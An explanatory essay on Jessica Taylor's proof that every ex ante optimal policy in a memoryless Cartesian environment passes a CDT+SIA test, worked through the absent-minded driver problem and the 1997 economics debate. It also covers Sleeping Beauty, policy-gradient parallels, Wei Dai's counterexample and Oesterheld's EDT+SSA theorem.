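# Taylor's result that every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy

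## The absent-minded driver and the dispute over how he should decide

In 2016 Jessica Taylor posted a proof on the Agent Foundations forum, a website for research on the theory of rational agents. The proof is about agents that choose based only on what they currently observe and remember nothing earlier. It shows that if such an agent follows a plan that is best as judged from the start, no different action at any point would have better expected effects, provided the agent weights the places it might be by how often it expects to be there. The converse is false, because some plans meet this condition but are still worse than another plan the agent could have followed.

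For an agent with perfect memory, the first half would be obvious, since a plan that is best at the outset stays best while the agent carries it out. This seems to fail under imperfect recall, where an agent loses information it once had. Economists argued about this in the 1990s, mostly using one example.

### The driver and his plan

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagined a man in a bar planning his drive home. Home is off the second exit of the highway, and getting there is worth 4. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two junctions look alike, and he knows that at either one he won't be able to tell which it is or remember whether he has already passed the other.

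Piccione and Rubinstein called the driver's condition absentmindedness, the special case of imperfect recall in which an agent does not know whether it has already faced its current choice. The condition is fairly common in everyday life. In *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013) mention that two of their mothers take blood-pressure pills every day and often cannot remember whether they have taken that day's.

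A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each observation, the probability of each action. The driver only ever observes "a junction", so his policy is a single number p, the chance that he continues. He makes the draw afresh at each junction. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, and reaches the motel if he continues twice, so judged from the bar his trip is worth

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

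The slope of this expression, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the trip's expected value is 4/3. This is the driver's *ex ante optimal* policy, the one with the highest expected value as judged from the start.

The driver does better if he randomises afresh at each junction. He gets 0 if he always exits and 1 if he always continues. If he tosses a coin once in the bar and applies the result to both junctions, his expected payoff is the average of these two, and he never gets home. If he tosses a coin at each junction, his expected payoff is 1.25. Piccione and Rubinstein reproduce Isbell's 1957 result that randomising afresh can beat every deterministic plan only where there is absentmindedness.

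### Decision theories and beliefs about location

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that looks best from the start, without first updating on what it has observed. The driver therefore continues with probability 2/3 at each intersection.

The two older theories evaluate the driver's choice from the junction where he makes it. Causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause, including one's own choices at other times. Evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act with the best expected outcome given that one chooses it, counting what that choice shows about one's other choices. Suppose the driver's settled habit is to exit, so that any junction he reaches must be the first, and he considers continuing. Under CDT, if he continues here, he will still exit at the next junction and get home,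 for a payoff of 4. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) uses this case to illustrate the causal view. Under EDT, continuing here is evidence that he will also continue at the next junction, so he should expect to end up at the motel, for a payoff of 1.

In general, a driver at a junction also needs some belief about which junction it is. There are two competing rules for forming this belief, and the standard example used to distinguish them is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty doesn't know which day it is when she wakes, and she must decide how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

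The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each place one might be by the expected number of times one is there. Beauty expects half a waking on heads-Monday, half on tails-Monday and half on tails-Tuesday, so each gets 1/3. The form of the self-sampling assumption (SSA) relevant here gives each whole history its ordinary probability, then splits it equally among the moments in that history that match one's observation. Heads-Monday therefore gets 1/2, and the two tails wakings get 1/4 each. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) call the SIA rule "generalised thirding". Philosophers have not settled which answer is correct, and in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* Conitzer describes the controversy as still significant.

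Piccione and Rubinstein had both rules under other names. They called SIA beliefs "consistent" and SSA beliefs "Z-consistent", and one of their examples has Beauty's structure exactly. They professed no firm view about which was right, but they adopted SIA and pointed out a cost of SSA. Offer Beauty a bet at every waking: she wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. With SSA beliefs each bet looks worth 5 cents to her, so she accepts. Half the time she then wins $1.10, and half the time she loses $2, for an average loss of 45 cents. With SIA beliefs each bet looks like a loss of 30 cents and she declines. (The argument assumes that she values each bet on its own, as a causal decision theorist would.)

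### The puzzle at the junction

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise. He leaves the bar planning to continue, since that is worth 1 and exiting is worth 0. When he reaches a junction, by either rule he is equally likely to be at the first or the second, because his plan takes him through both. Exiting now is worth 0 at the first and 4 at the second, an average of 2, while continuing is worth 1. He therefore wants to abandon his plan, even though he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences have not changed. If he then reflects that he would have reasoned the same way earlier, he must conclude that he is at the first junction, since he would otherwise have exited already. He should then continue after all, which makes the two junctions equally likely again and restarts the reasoning.

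Piccione and Rubinstein saw a clash in this problem between two principles that both seem to demand little. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not re-examine it unless his information or preferences change. The second is that he should maximise expected payoff at every moment, given his beliefs at that moment.

Randomising does not remove the trouble by itself. Let α be the driver's probability that he is at the first junction, and suppose he takes himself to be choosing p for this junction and for any later one. Call this the *rest-of-trip* reading. At the first junction his choice is worth 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar. At the second it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. So he maximises

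α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

He holds α fixed while he varies p because his beliefs about where he is come from the policy he thinks he has been following, not the one he is now considering. Setting the slope to zero gives p = (7α − 3)/(6α), or p = 0 if that is negative. This equals 2/3 only if α = 1, which means he is certain he has not yet passed a junction.

He has no business being certain. If his policy is to continue with chance q, he visits the first junction once per trip and the second q times on average, so by SIA α = 1/(1 + q). Substituting this in gives

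p = (4 − 3q)/6.

If the driver starts with the plan he made at the bar, q = 2/3, then his probability of being at the first junction is α = 3/5, and he prefers to continue with probability only 1/3. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 should be more confident that he is at the first junction (α = 3/4), which raises his preferred probability to 1/2. The corrections get smaller and converge to the point where p = q. There 6q = 4 − 3q, so q = 4/9.

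This is the only policy that a driver reasoning in this way would not want to revise. Its expected payoff, calculated from the bar, is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than he would expect to get by tossing a coin at each junction.

### Choosing for this junction only

Piccione and Rubinstein then assumed instead that the driver controls only his present choice. They write that discussions with Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson helped them. They describe the driver as a collection of selves, one for each occasion of choice. The self at the other junction continues with probability q whatever the present self does. We will call this the *single-junction* reading.

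Here q is again 2/3 and α is 3/5. If he exits now, he gets 0 with probability 3/5 and 4 with probability 2/5, for an expected payoff of 8/5. If he continues now and is at the first junction, his other self exits with probability 1/3 and continues with probability 2/3, so his expected payoff is 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. If he continues at the second junction, he gets 1. The expected payoff of continuing is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, the same as for exiting, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

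No other value of q passes. The expected payoff of continuing minus that of exiting is (4 − 6q)/(1 + q), which is positive below 2/3 and negative above it. At q = 4/9, the resting point of the rest-of-trip reading, the driver would strictly prefer to continue. The numerator 4 − 6q is also the slope of the trip's value as judged from the bar, and Taylor's proof explains why the two match in general.

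Piccione and Rubinstein turned this check into a condition on policies in any decision problem of the kind. For a given observation, let μ(h) be the SIA probability of being at the point h, and let V(h, a) be the expected payoff of taking action a at h this once and following the policy on every later occasion. A policy is **modified multiself consistent** if, for every observation that can occur under it and every action a that it sometimes takes there, no alternative action a′ satisfies

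Σ μ(h) V(h, a′) > Σ μ(h) V(h, a),

where the sums run over all the points that produce that observation. Their Proposition 3 is one line long: every optimal policy is modified multiself consistent.

In Taylor's terms, μ is SIA and V is CDT. Her result is therefore very close to one that economists had proved nineteen years earlier. The choice of SIA matters because, according to Piccione and Rubinstein, the driver's best policy fails the check if he uses SSA weights. The result also depends on the assumption that decision points fall into separate groups, and that the agent can't tell apart the points within a group. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board relaxes that assumption and constructs a counterexample.

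Piccione and Rubinstein found a condition that removes the puzzle, but they did not fully endorse it. They agreed that committing oneself to the best policy is the right rule of behaviour, but doubted the account of how the driver reasons at the junction. On one reading, he treats his later conduct as fixed whatever he does now, and on the other, he expects to repeat whatever he decides now. They found some appeal in both readings and thought neither "universally valid". They also raised the more drastic possibility of not maximising expected payoff in such cases. In Leonard Savage's classic theory of rational choice, a state of the world must be independent of the act being chosen, but whether the driver is at the second junction depends on what he does at junctions.

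### Aumann, Hart and Perry's reply

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) called the example provocative and worthwhile but denied that it contained a paradox. They described the original analysis as "unsound" in an earlier version of their abstract, then softened this to "questionable".

Their argument, which Levati and colleagues also work through in formulas, rests on two requirements. The first is that a driver at one junction can determine what he does there but not what he does at the other, because he isn't there. The second is that he reasons the same way at both junctions and knows it. The rest-of-trip reading violates the first requirement, since it lets a driver at the first junction decide what happens at the second. Together the requirements lead to the single-junction check, in which the driver takes the chance q at the other junction as given, finds the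 best choice at his own, and accepts a policy only if the choice here and the chance there can be the same. The best policy from the bar always passes this check when the driver can randomise. So he should settle on 2/3 before setting out, and he will find no reason to change it on the road.

Under the best policy, the driver's expected payoff is 4/3 in the bar but 8/5 at a junction, which is odd because he was certain to reach a junction. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, study this kind of shift with a passenger in a car that continues with probability 1/2 at each junction. At the start and at each junction, someone offers her a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start the chance of that is 1/4, so the ticket loses $5 on average. At a junction she assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first and 1/3 to being at the second, which makes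 the chance 1/3, so the ticket gains $3.33 on average. Refusing at the start and buying at junctions is consistent, because a passenger who buys at every junction holds two tickets on exactly those trips that get past the first exit. Her purchases gain $5 per trip on average, which equals $3.33 times the 1.5 junctions she expects to reach. Her best plan at the start therefore already includes buying at every junction.

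A blogger writing as dadadarren (2021), in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, objects that calculating at the junction is unnecessary. Other policies can also pass the single-junction check, and Aumann and colleagues then choose whichever was best from the start. This is a fair complaint about how to find the best policy. But Aumann and colleagues were defending a narrower claim, that the driver's plan does not conflict with his reasoning at the junction, and for that it is enough that the best policy passes the check.

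People do change their plans in the laboratory. Levati and colleagues had participants choose a chance of continuing for each of 56 highway maps. Participants first chose a single plan for both junctions, then later chose again in a long shuffled sequence where each map appeared twice, once for each junction. They exited more often in the second stage in all four versions of the experiment. Each later choice governed only one junction, so under the single-junction reading, people who had planned well had no reason to exit more often. The experiment is good evidence that the pull towards exiting is real, but it cannot settle whether that pull is rational.

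Other contributors to the same 1997 journal symposium also arrived at 2/3, by different routes. Gilboa replaced the driver with two separate agents, equally likely to move first, each of whom takes the other's behaviour as given. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied to all the contributors and said they were "still confused". They noted that Gilboa's game has a second equilibrium, in which one agent exits and the other continues, and that it is worth 2, more than any absent-minded driver can achieve. Aumann and colleagues had said that only a "mysterious psychic process" could let a driver control a junction where he isn't. Piccione and Rubinstein asked in return what mysterious process convinces him that a change of mind now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances a few minutes later. This is the evidential decision theorist's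 complaint against CDT. Proposition 3 doesn't answer it, because it establishes only that a causal reasoner with SIA beliefs can consistently follow the best policy, not that one ought to reason causally.

They also insisted, correctly, that the problem keeps its full force when the driver cannot randomise. If he must either always exit or always continue, both policies fail even the single-junction check. He prefers to exit when he expects to continue (2 against 1), and to continue when he expects to exit (4 against 0). Aumann and colleagues' agreement between plan and action therefore requires a driver who can randomise.

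Their last example was a new scenario, in which a computer program works out the driver's policy at each junction. It then prompts him to type Y to carry out the result, or N to erase the program and install one that continues with some fixed chance at this junction and any later one. In this scenario, he does control the rest of the trip. Suppose the program's policy is to continue with chance 2/3, the replacement would continue with chance 1/3, and the driver believes he typed Y at any earlier junction. His expected payoff is then 8/5 if he types Y and 9/5 if he types N, so he should type N and discard the policy that was best when he planned at the bar.

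But the prompt also changes which plan is best from the bar. If the driver knows the prompt is coming and plans to type N a quarter of the time, his trip is worth 1.375 as judged from the bar, compared with 4/3 if he always types Y. He gains because an N typed at the first junction carries over to the second, where he wants to exit more often. So when he plans for the prompt, he favours typing N some of the time, both at the bar and at the junction.

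## How to test a policy, and why the best policy always passes

Taylor's 2016 post, *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, extends the single-junction check to a much wider class of problems and proves that the best policy always passes. She found UDT "philosophically satisfying" but "not a very direct algorithm", because the agent has to search through whole policies. She wanted a better intuition for how such an agent acts, and hoped this would sometimes lead to a fast algorithm.

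### The model

A *memoryless Cartesian environment* is a decision problem with a clean boundary between the agent and the world. The agent learns about the world only through its observations and affects it only through its actions. The environment consists of:

- a set of states, including the initial state where every run begins (the driver's are the two junctions and the three places where he can end up);
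- a subset of terminal states, where the run stops, and a utility function that gives the value of each (0, 4 and 1 for the driver);
- a set of observations, and an observation function that gives what the agent sees in each state (the driver sees "a junction" at both junctions);
- a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.

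At each step the agent sees only its current observation and draws an action from its policy.

Taylor also assumes that the expected number of steps is finite, whatever state the agent starts from and whatever policy it follows. This excludes a ring road that a driver could circle forever, even if only a bad policy would make the driver do so. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, use a similar model but assume only that every run ends with probability 1, and then prove that the expected number of steps is finite.

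### The test

The test uses four quantities, all calculated for one fixed policy π. The first two are values. V(s) is the agent's expected utility from state s onwards if it follows π. Q(s, a) is its expected utility if it takes action a in s this once and follows π afterwards. In a terminal state V(s) is just the utility of that state. In any other state, with observation o,

V(s) = Σ π(a | o) Q(s, a), summing over actions a,

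Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over next states s′,

where T is the transition function. These definitions refer to each other, but the values are well defined because the expected length of a run is finite.

The other two quantities are about location. F(s) is the expected number of times the agent visits s in a run, which can be more than 1. The SIA weight of s given observation o, written W(s | o), is F(s) if the agent observes o in s, and 0 otherwise.

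The *score* of an action a on observation o is then

Σ W(s | o) Q(s, a), summing over states s.

A policy passes the **CDT+SIA test** if, for every observation, each action it sometimes takes has the highest score of all available actions. The CDT part is Q, which is computed by changing one action and keeping the agent's behaviour at all other times the same.

This test is nearly the same as Piccione and Rubinstein's modified multiself consistency, with Q(s, a) in place of their V(h, a), but its SIA weights do not add up to 1. Dividing the weights by their total would turn them into probabilities without changing which action scores highest. However, if the policy never leads to the observation, the total is zero and the division is impossible. Piccione and Rubinstein avoided this problem by restricting their condition to observations that can occur under the policy. With Taylor's unnormalised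 weights, every action on an observation that cannot occur scores 0, so the test rules none of them out.

For a driver who continues with probability p, the quantities are:

| State | Expected visits | Q if he exits | Q if he continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | 1 | 0 | 4 − 3p |
| Second junction | p | 4 | 1 |

Exiting scores 1 × 0 + p × 4 = 4p. Continuing scores (4 − 3p) + p = 4 − 2p. A policy of sometimes doing each passes only if the two scores are equal, which happens only at p = 2/3. Always exiting fails because continuing scores higher (4 against 0), and always continuing fails because exiting scores higher (4 against 2). So p = 2/3 is the only policy that passes. At p = 2/3, both scores are 8/3, and dividing by the 5/3 junctions he expects to meet gives 8/5, the value Piccione and Rubinstein found for each option.

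### The proof

Suppose the policy sometimes takes action b on observation o, and let a be some other action. Suppose we then move a small probability ε from b to a, so that the agent is slightly more likely to take a when it observes o. Let D(s) be the rate at which V(s) changes as ε increases from zero.

The shift can affect V(s) in two ways. If the agent observes o in s, the shift changes what it does there, which contributes Q(s, a) − Q(s, b). The shift can also change what the agent does later, and therefore the value of the next state. So for any state that is not terminal,

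D(s) = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), if the agent observes o in s] + Σ P(s′ | s) D(s′),

where P(s′ | s) is the probability that s′ comes next under the original policy. In a terminal state D is zero, because the utility there is fixed.

The same equation holds for the next state, so we can substitute it into the right-hand side, then do the same for the state after that, and so on until the run ends. Starting from the initial state s₀, this adds up Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) over every visit to a state where the agent observes o. The agent expects to visit each such state F(s) times, so

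D(s₀) = Σ W(s | o) [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].

The right-hand side is the score of a minus the score of b. The left-hand side is the rate at which the policy's expected utility, judged from the start, changes with the shift.

If a policy fails the test, then on some observation it sometimes takes an action b even though another action a has a higher score. D(s₀) is positive for this pair, so moving a small enough probability from b to a improves the policy. Since a best policy can't be improved, it must pass the test.

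For the driver, the score of continuing minus the score of exiting is (4 − 2p) − 4p = 4 − 6p. This is also the slope, with respect to p, of the trip's expected value as judged from the bar.

It may seem surprising that causal reasoning works here. A change of policy affects the driver's behaviour at both junctions, but a causal reasoner considers changing his action at one and leaving the other alone. The explanation is that the difference is negligible for small changes. If the driver increases p by ε, the value of his trip changes by

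(4 − 6p)ε − 3ε².

The first term is the sum of the effects of changing his behaviour at each junction separately. The second is the extra effect of changing it at both. As ε shrinks, the second term shrinks much faster than the first, so the separate effects determine whether a small shift is an improvement.

The weights must be expected numbers of visits because the shift applies on every visit. With SSA weights, a driver who continues with probability 2/3 would assign probability 2/3 to being at the first junction and 1/3 to being at the second. Continuing would seem worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he would want to change a policy that he cannot improve.

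### Why the agent must be able to randomise

Some best policies involve no randomising. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a problem in which an agent makes up to three choices between L and R. It cannot tell the first two apart, but it recognises the third. Choosing L three times pays 1, choosing L, then R, then R pays 3, and anything else pays 0. The best policy is always to choose L. At the first two choices, L scores 2 and R scores 0, so the policy passes. But an agent that believed it was setting all its remaining choices at once would prefer R for all of them, because that would appear to be worth 1.5 instead of 1.

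If the absent-minded driver cannot randomise, even his best policy, which is to always continue, fails the test. He would do better to exit with a small probability, but he can't. The proof does not apply to him because it relies on being able to shift a small amount of probability from one action to another.

This problem arises only when the same observation can occur more than once in a run. Piccione and Rubinstein's proof of Isbell's result shows why. If an observation occurs at most once and the rest of the policy is held fixed, the expected payoff is a constant plus a probability-weighted average of fixed values, one for each action. The agent therefore does at least as well by always taking the action with the highest value. Repeating this for each observation turns any policy into an unrandomised one that is at least as good, so the best unrandomised policy is also the best policy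 overall and passes the test.

An observation can also recur without anyone forgetting anything. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a content recommendation system that runs separately on many people's phones and cannot communicate with its developers during the day. The developers want to learn what people like. If every phone follows the same deterministic policy, all users see the same content and the developers learn very little, so a policy that picks content at random is better.

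### What was already known

Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 3 covers finite decision trees, where runs have a limited length and the agent never returns to the same point. They proved it by differentiating the expected payoff directly. For the driver, let c be the probability of continuing and e the probability of exiting, so his expected payoff is 4ce + c². If c and e are treated as separate variables, the derivative is 4e + 2c with respect to c and 4c with respect to e. Substituting c = p and e = 1 − p gives 4 − 2p and 4p, which are the scores of continuing and exiting. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state the general rule that the unnormalised causal value of an action is the partial derivative of expected utility with respect to that action's probability.

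Taylor's model allows states to recur, so runs can be arbitrarily long. For example, suppose there are roadworks after the second exit. A driver who continues past it is sent back to the first junction with probability 2/3, and otherwise reaches the motel. The value of his trip is now

(12p − 11p²) / (3 − 2p²),

which is highest at p = 3/4, where it equals 3/2. Under this policy he expects to meet the first junction 1.6 times and the second 1.2 times. Exiting scores 1.2 × 4 = 4.8. Continuing is worth 2 at the first junction and 4/3 at the second, so it scores 1.6 × 2 + 1.2 × 4/3, which is also 4.8.

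The value of the trip is now a ratio of two polynomials in p, rather than a single polynomial as it always is in a finite tree. According to *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025), Müller and Montúfar proved in 2022 that expected rewards under memoryless policies are such ratios in general.

Machine learning researchers had studied recurring states before Taylor, in *partially observable Markov decision processes* (POMDPs). In these control problems, actions and chance determine how the state changes, and the controller receives only partial information about the state. Taylor called her analysis "quite similar" to earlier work on POMDPs with memoryless controllers. She wrote that the main difference was that her agent knows how its environment works, while earlier researchers usually studied agents that have to learn this.

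*Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, 1995) fits this description. Its learner chooses actions based only on its current "message" and starts with no information about the environment except the number of messages and actions. It estimates the value of each action on each message by averaging over the times it has received that message, so each hidden state counts in proportion to how often it occurs. The paper proves that a small policy change alters the average reward, to first order, by the sum of the gains on each message, weighted by how often the message appears. The learner keeps shifting probability towards better actions until no action on any message is better than its current behaviour there. This stopping condition is essentially the CDT+SIA test, although the paper measures average reward per step over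 an endless run instead of a payoff at the end. *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies* (Williams and Singh, 1998) calls the policies the algorithm finds "locally optimal", which is also Taylor's term for a policy that passes her test.

The closest match to her proof is the *policy gradient theorem*, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved for any policy that varies smoothly with some adjustable parameter θ. They found that the rate at which expected reward changes with θ is

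Σ d(s) Σ (∂π(s, a)/∂θ) Q(s, a),

where the outer sum is over states and the inner one over actions. For a task that begins in a fixed state and eventually ends, with no discounting of later rewards, d(s) is the expected number of visits to s. To obtain Taylor's formula, let θ be the probability moved from b to a on observation o. The derivative of π is then +1 for a and −1 for b in every state where the agent observes o, and zero everywhere else. Sutton and colleagues even prove this version of the theorem in the same way, by expanding a recursive equation for the change in V. They credit Jaakkola and colleagues with a very similar result for POMDPs.

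Most of the mathematics was known by 2016, and Rachael Briggs had defended pairing CDT with SIA for some kinds of problem in 2010. Taylor's contribution was to combine the decision theory with a model in which states can recur, and to apply it to problems about predictors by treating the prediction as a simulated copy of the agent.

### An exact condition

Taylor's theorem shows that the best policy passes. Oesterheld and Conitzer later described exactly which policies pass, and Cooper and colleagues restate their result for problems with a single observation. Suppose we change a policy π slightly, so that the agent follows π with probability 1 − ε and takes action a with probability ε. The rate at which expected utility changes as ε increases from zero is the *directional derivative* towards a. A policy passes the CDT+SIA test if and only if this derivative is zero or negative for every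 action.

The derivative towards an action a equals a's score minus the policy's average score, which weights each action by how often the policy takes it. If every action the policy takes has the highest score, the average equals the highest score, so no action can score above it. If the policy sometimes takes a lower-scoring action, the average is below the highest score, so the derivative towards the highest-scoring action is positive.

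For the driver, the derivative towards always continuing is (1 − p)(4 − 6p), and the derivative towards always exiting is −p(4 − 6p). The first is positive when p is below 2/3 and the second is positive when p is above 2/3, so p = 2/3 is the only policy at which neither is positive.

Tewolde and colleagues proved the corresponding result for any number of observations. The policies that pass are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the problem of maximising expected utility. These points satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum but are not necessarily maxima.

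## How to tell the best policy from others that pass

A policy can pass the CDT+SIA test and still be a poor one. Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, showed this by changing the driver's payoffs. The first exit now pays 1, the second pays 0, and driving past both pays 2, so the driver should always continue. If he continues with probability p, his trip is worth

(1 − p) × 1 + p(1 − p) × 0 + p² × 2 = 1 − p + 2p².

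Exiting pays 1 at the first junction and nothing at the second, so it scores 1. Continuing is worth 2p at the first junction and 2 at the second, which he reaches p times on average, so it scores 4p. Three policies pass:

| Policy | Score of exiting | Score of continuing | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue (p = 1) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Always exit (p = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Continue with probability 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 7/8 |

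A driver who always exits knows he is at the first junction. If he continues this once, he expects to exit at the second junction and get 0, so he prefers to exit now and get 1. He would do better only by continuing at both junctions, but a causal reasoner never considers changing both choices together.

Continuing with probability 1/4 is the worst policy of all. If the driver raises p by ε, the value of his trip changes by

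(4p − 1)ε + 2ε².

Changing p from 1/4 in either direction is an improvement, and the whole gain comes from the second term because the first is zero. A causal reasoner ignores the second term and so misses this gain. Ignoring it lost nothing in the original driver's problem, because there the term was −3ε².

Taylor calls policies that pass "locally optimal", which is imprecise. Always exiting is a local optimum, since small departures from it make the trip worse, but p = 1/4 also passes and is a minimum.

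### More ways to pass

Bad policies can also pass when the agent always knows which choice it is facing. In a game from *Imperfect-Recall Games*, an agent chooses left or right, forgets what it chose, then chooses again. It gets 2 if it goes right both times, 1 if it goes left both times, and 0 otherwise. Going left both times passes, because changing either choice alone reduces the payoff to 0. Going right with probability 1/3 each time also passes, though it is worth only 2/3. If the payoff for going right twice were a million, going left twice would still pass and be worth 1, so a passing policy can fall short of the best one by any amount. Taylor compared this to cooperative games, in which people with a common goal can settle on an arrangement that none of them can improve alone, even though a better one exists.

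Even when the agent has perfect memory, a policy can pass without being the best if it avoids some observation. Suppose an agent can stop and get 1, or go on to a second, recognisable choice between 5 and 0. The policy "stop, but choose 0 if you ever get there" passes Taylor's version of the test. Stopping is better than going on because the agent would then choose 0, and the test does not rule out choosing 0 because the agent never faces that choice.

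dadadarren retells an example from Aumann and colleagues with three identical junctions, whose exits pay 7, 0 and 22, while driving past all three pays 2. The trip is worth

7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³.

The policies that pass are p = 0, worth 7; p = 7/30, worth about 6.31; and p = 1/2, worth 6.5. The best is p = 0, which means always exiting.

The driver would choose the wrong policy if he compared these policies by what he expects to get once he is at a junction. If he always exits, he expects 7. If he continues with probability 1/2, SIA gives the three junctions probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and his expected payoffs there are 6.5, 6 and 12. The average is 50/7, or about 7.14, so the worse policy looks better.

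Aumann and colleagues answered that players in a coordination game cannot choose an equilibrium once they are playing, and that an absent-minded driver can coordinate with himself only when he plans the trip. dadadarren finds this ad hoc, since even separate people might well choose the equilibrium that gives each of them the most. A commenter on the post gives what seems a better reason to ignore the 50/7, which is that it averages over junctions instead of trips. A trip that ends at the third exit yields 22 once but is counted three times in the average. The driver gets one payoff per trip, so he should compare policies by their value at the start of the trip.

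### The slogan "UDT = CDT+SIA"

In 2019 Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, argued that Taylor's model brings CDT, EDT and UDT together. He repeated a common abbreviation of her result, "UDT = CDT+SIA", but noted that the best policies are only some of those that pass. He suggested that CDT+SIA was equivalent to UDT1.0, the version of UDT that chooses an action for its current observation only. He thought it lacked only the ability to coordinate choices across different observations, which UDT1.1 has because it chooses a whole policy for all observations together.

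Dai replied with his variant of the absent-minded driver problem, which has only one observation, so there is nothing to coordinate across observations. Under UDT1.0, the driver continues. CDT+SIA still permits him to exit every time, which Dai thought "obviously crazy". He ranked UDT1.0 above EDT+SSA, and EDT+SSA above CDT+SIA. By his account, CDT+SIA cannot coordinate even agents who observe the same thing, and EDT+SSA can coordinate only agents who do. UDT1.0 can probably coordinate agents who observe different things in some cases, though other cases seem to need UDT1.1. Demski added notes to his post saying that his equations were wrong.

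Taylor concluded that a UDT agent does CDT+SIA "with some method for making sure the resulting policy is globally optimal". Her theorem doesn't supply that method, and in Dai's variant a driver without it may get 1 instead of 2.

### A parallel theorem for EDT and SSA

Dai included EDT+SSA because Caspar Oesterheld had proved, in a comment on Taylor's post, that the best policy also passes an EDT+SSA test. In this test, an agent that observes o considers some new behaviour, which may be random. It assumes that it will behave that way whenever it observes o, and that the rest of its policy won't change.

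Under SSA, the matching moments within a history share its probability, but they all lead to the same final payoff, so adding their shares together restores the probability of the whole history. Given that o occurs, the expected payoff is therefore

Σ P(h) U(h) / P(o occurs), summing over histories h that contain o.

The agent's behaviour on o makes no difference until the agent observes o, so it cannot affect whether o ever occurs or what happens in histories without o. Any behaviour on o that maximises this sum therefore also maximises expected utility from the start, given the rest of the policy. A best policy already behaves this way on every observation, so it passes.

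For the absent-minded driver, every trip contains a junction, and his expected payoff at a junction is 4p − 3p², the same as it was in the bar. This calculation doesn't depend on his beliefs about location. Oesterheld agreed with Dai about this and said he had included the beliefs only to get a recognisable version of EDT.

EDT+SSA is a stricter test than CDT+SIA. Every policy that passes EDT+SSA also passes CDT+SIA, but Tewolde and colleagues give an example where a policy passes only CDT+SIA. The agent chooses L, C or R on one observation and X or Y on another. The sequence L, R, X gives a utility of 5, the sequence R, Y gives 1, and any other sequence gives 0.

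The policy of choosing C, and X if the agent gets the chance, is worth 0. It passes CDT+SIA because a single departure from C cannot complete the sequence L, R, X, but it fails EDT+SSA because an agent that mixed L and R equally would get 5/4 in expectation. R followed by Y is worth only 1 but still passes EDT+SSA, because the agent would have to change its behaviour on both observations to do better.

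When there is only one observation, EDT+SSA accepts only the best policies, so it handles Dai's variant correctly. When no observation can occur twice in a run, the two tests are the same, and going left twice passes both.

### What the result says about anthropics

It is tempting to read Taylor's theorem as evidence that SIA is the right way to form beliefs about one's location. Oesterheld's theorem makes an equally good case for SSA, provided the agent follows EDT. The original driver shows what happens with all four pairings:

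| Pairing | Chance of continuing | Value from the bar |
|---|---|---|
| CDT+SIA | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| EDT+SSA | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| EDT+SIA | about 0.53 | 1.275 |
| CDT+SSA | about 0.74 | 1.316 |

An evidential driver assumes that he uses the same p at both junctions. With SIA, his probability of being at the first is 1/(1 + p), and this changes as he considers different values of p. (The driver who arrived at 4/9 held it fixed.) As Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, calculates, the expected payoff is

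[(4p − 3p²) + p(4 − 3p)] / (1 + p) = (8p − 6p²) / (1 + p),

which is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53.

A causal driver with SSA beliefs takes his chance q of continuing at the other junction as given. Trips that end at the first exit have probability 1 − q, and the rest split their probability equally between the two junctions. His probability of being at the first junction is therefore 1 − q/2. Continuing beats exiting by 4 − 3q there, and loses to it by 3 at the second junction. He is indifferent when

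(1 − q/2)(4 − 3q) − 3q/2 = 0,

or 3q² − 13q + 8 = 0, which gives q = (13 − √73)/6, about 0.74.

The driver has to account for his policy operating twice on the longer trips. SIA does this by giving those trips more weight, and EDT does it by counting the effects of both choices. CDT+SIA and EDT+SSA therefore each account for it once, while EDT+SIA does so twice and CDT+SSA not at all. So Taylor's theorem gives someone a reason to adopt SIA only if they already accept CDT and think that reasoning in the middle of a problem should endorse the best policy.

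The numbers in the table depend on how one defines the pairings. In *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz (2015) reports that all four lead to "interestingly different solutions". His earlier work shows two places where differences can arise.

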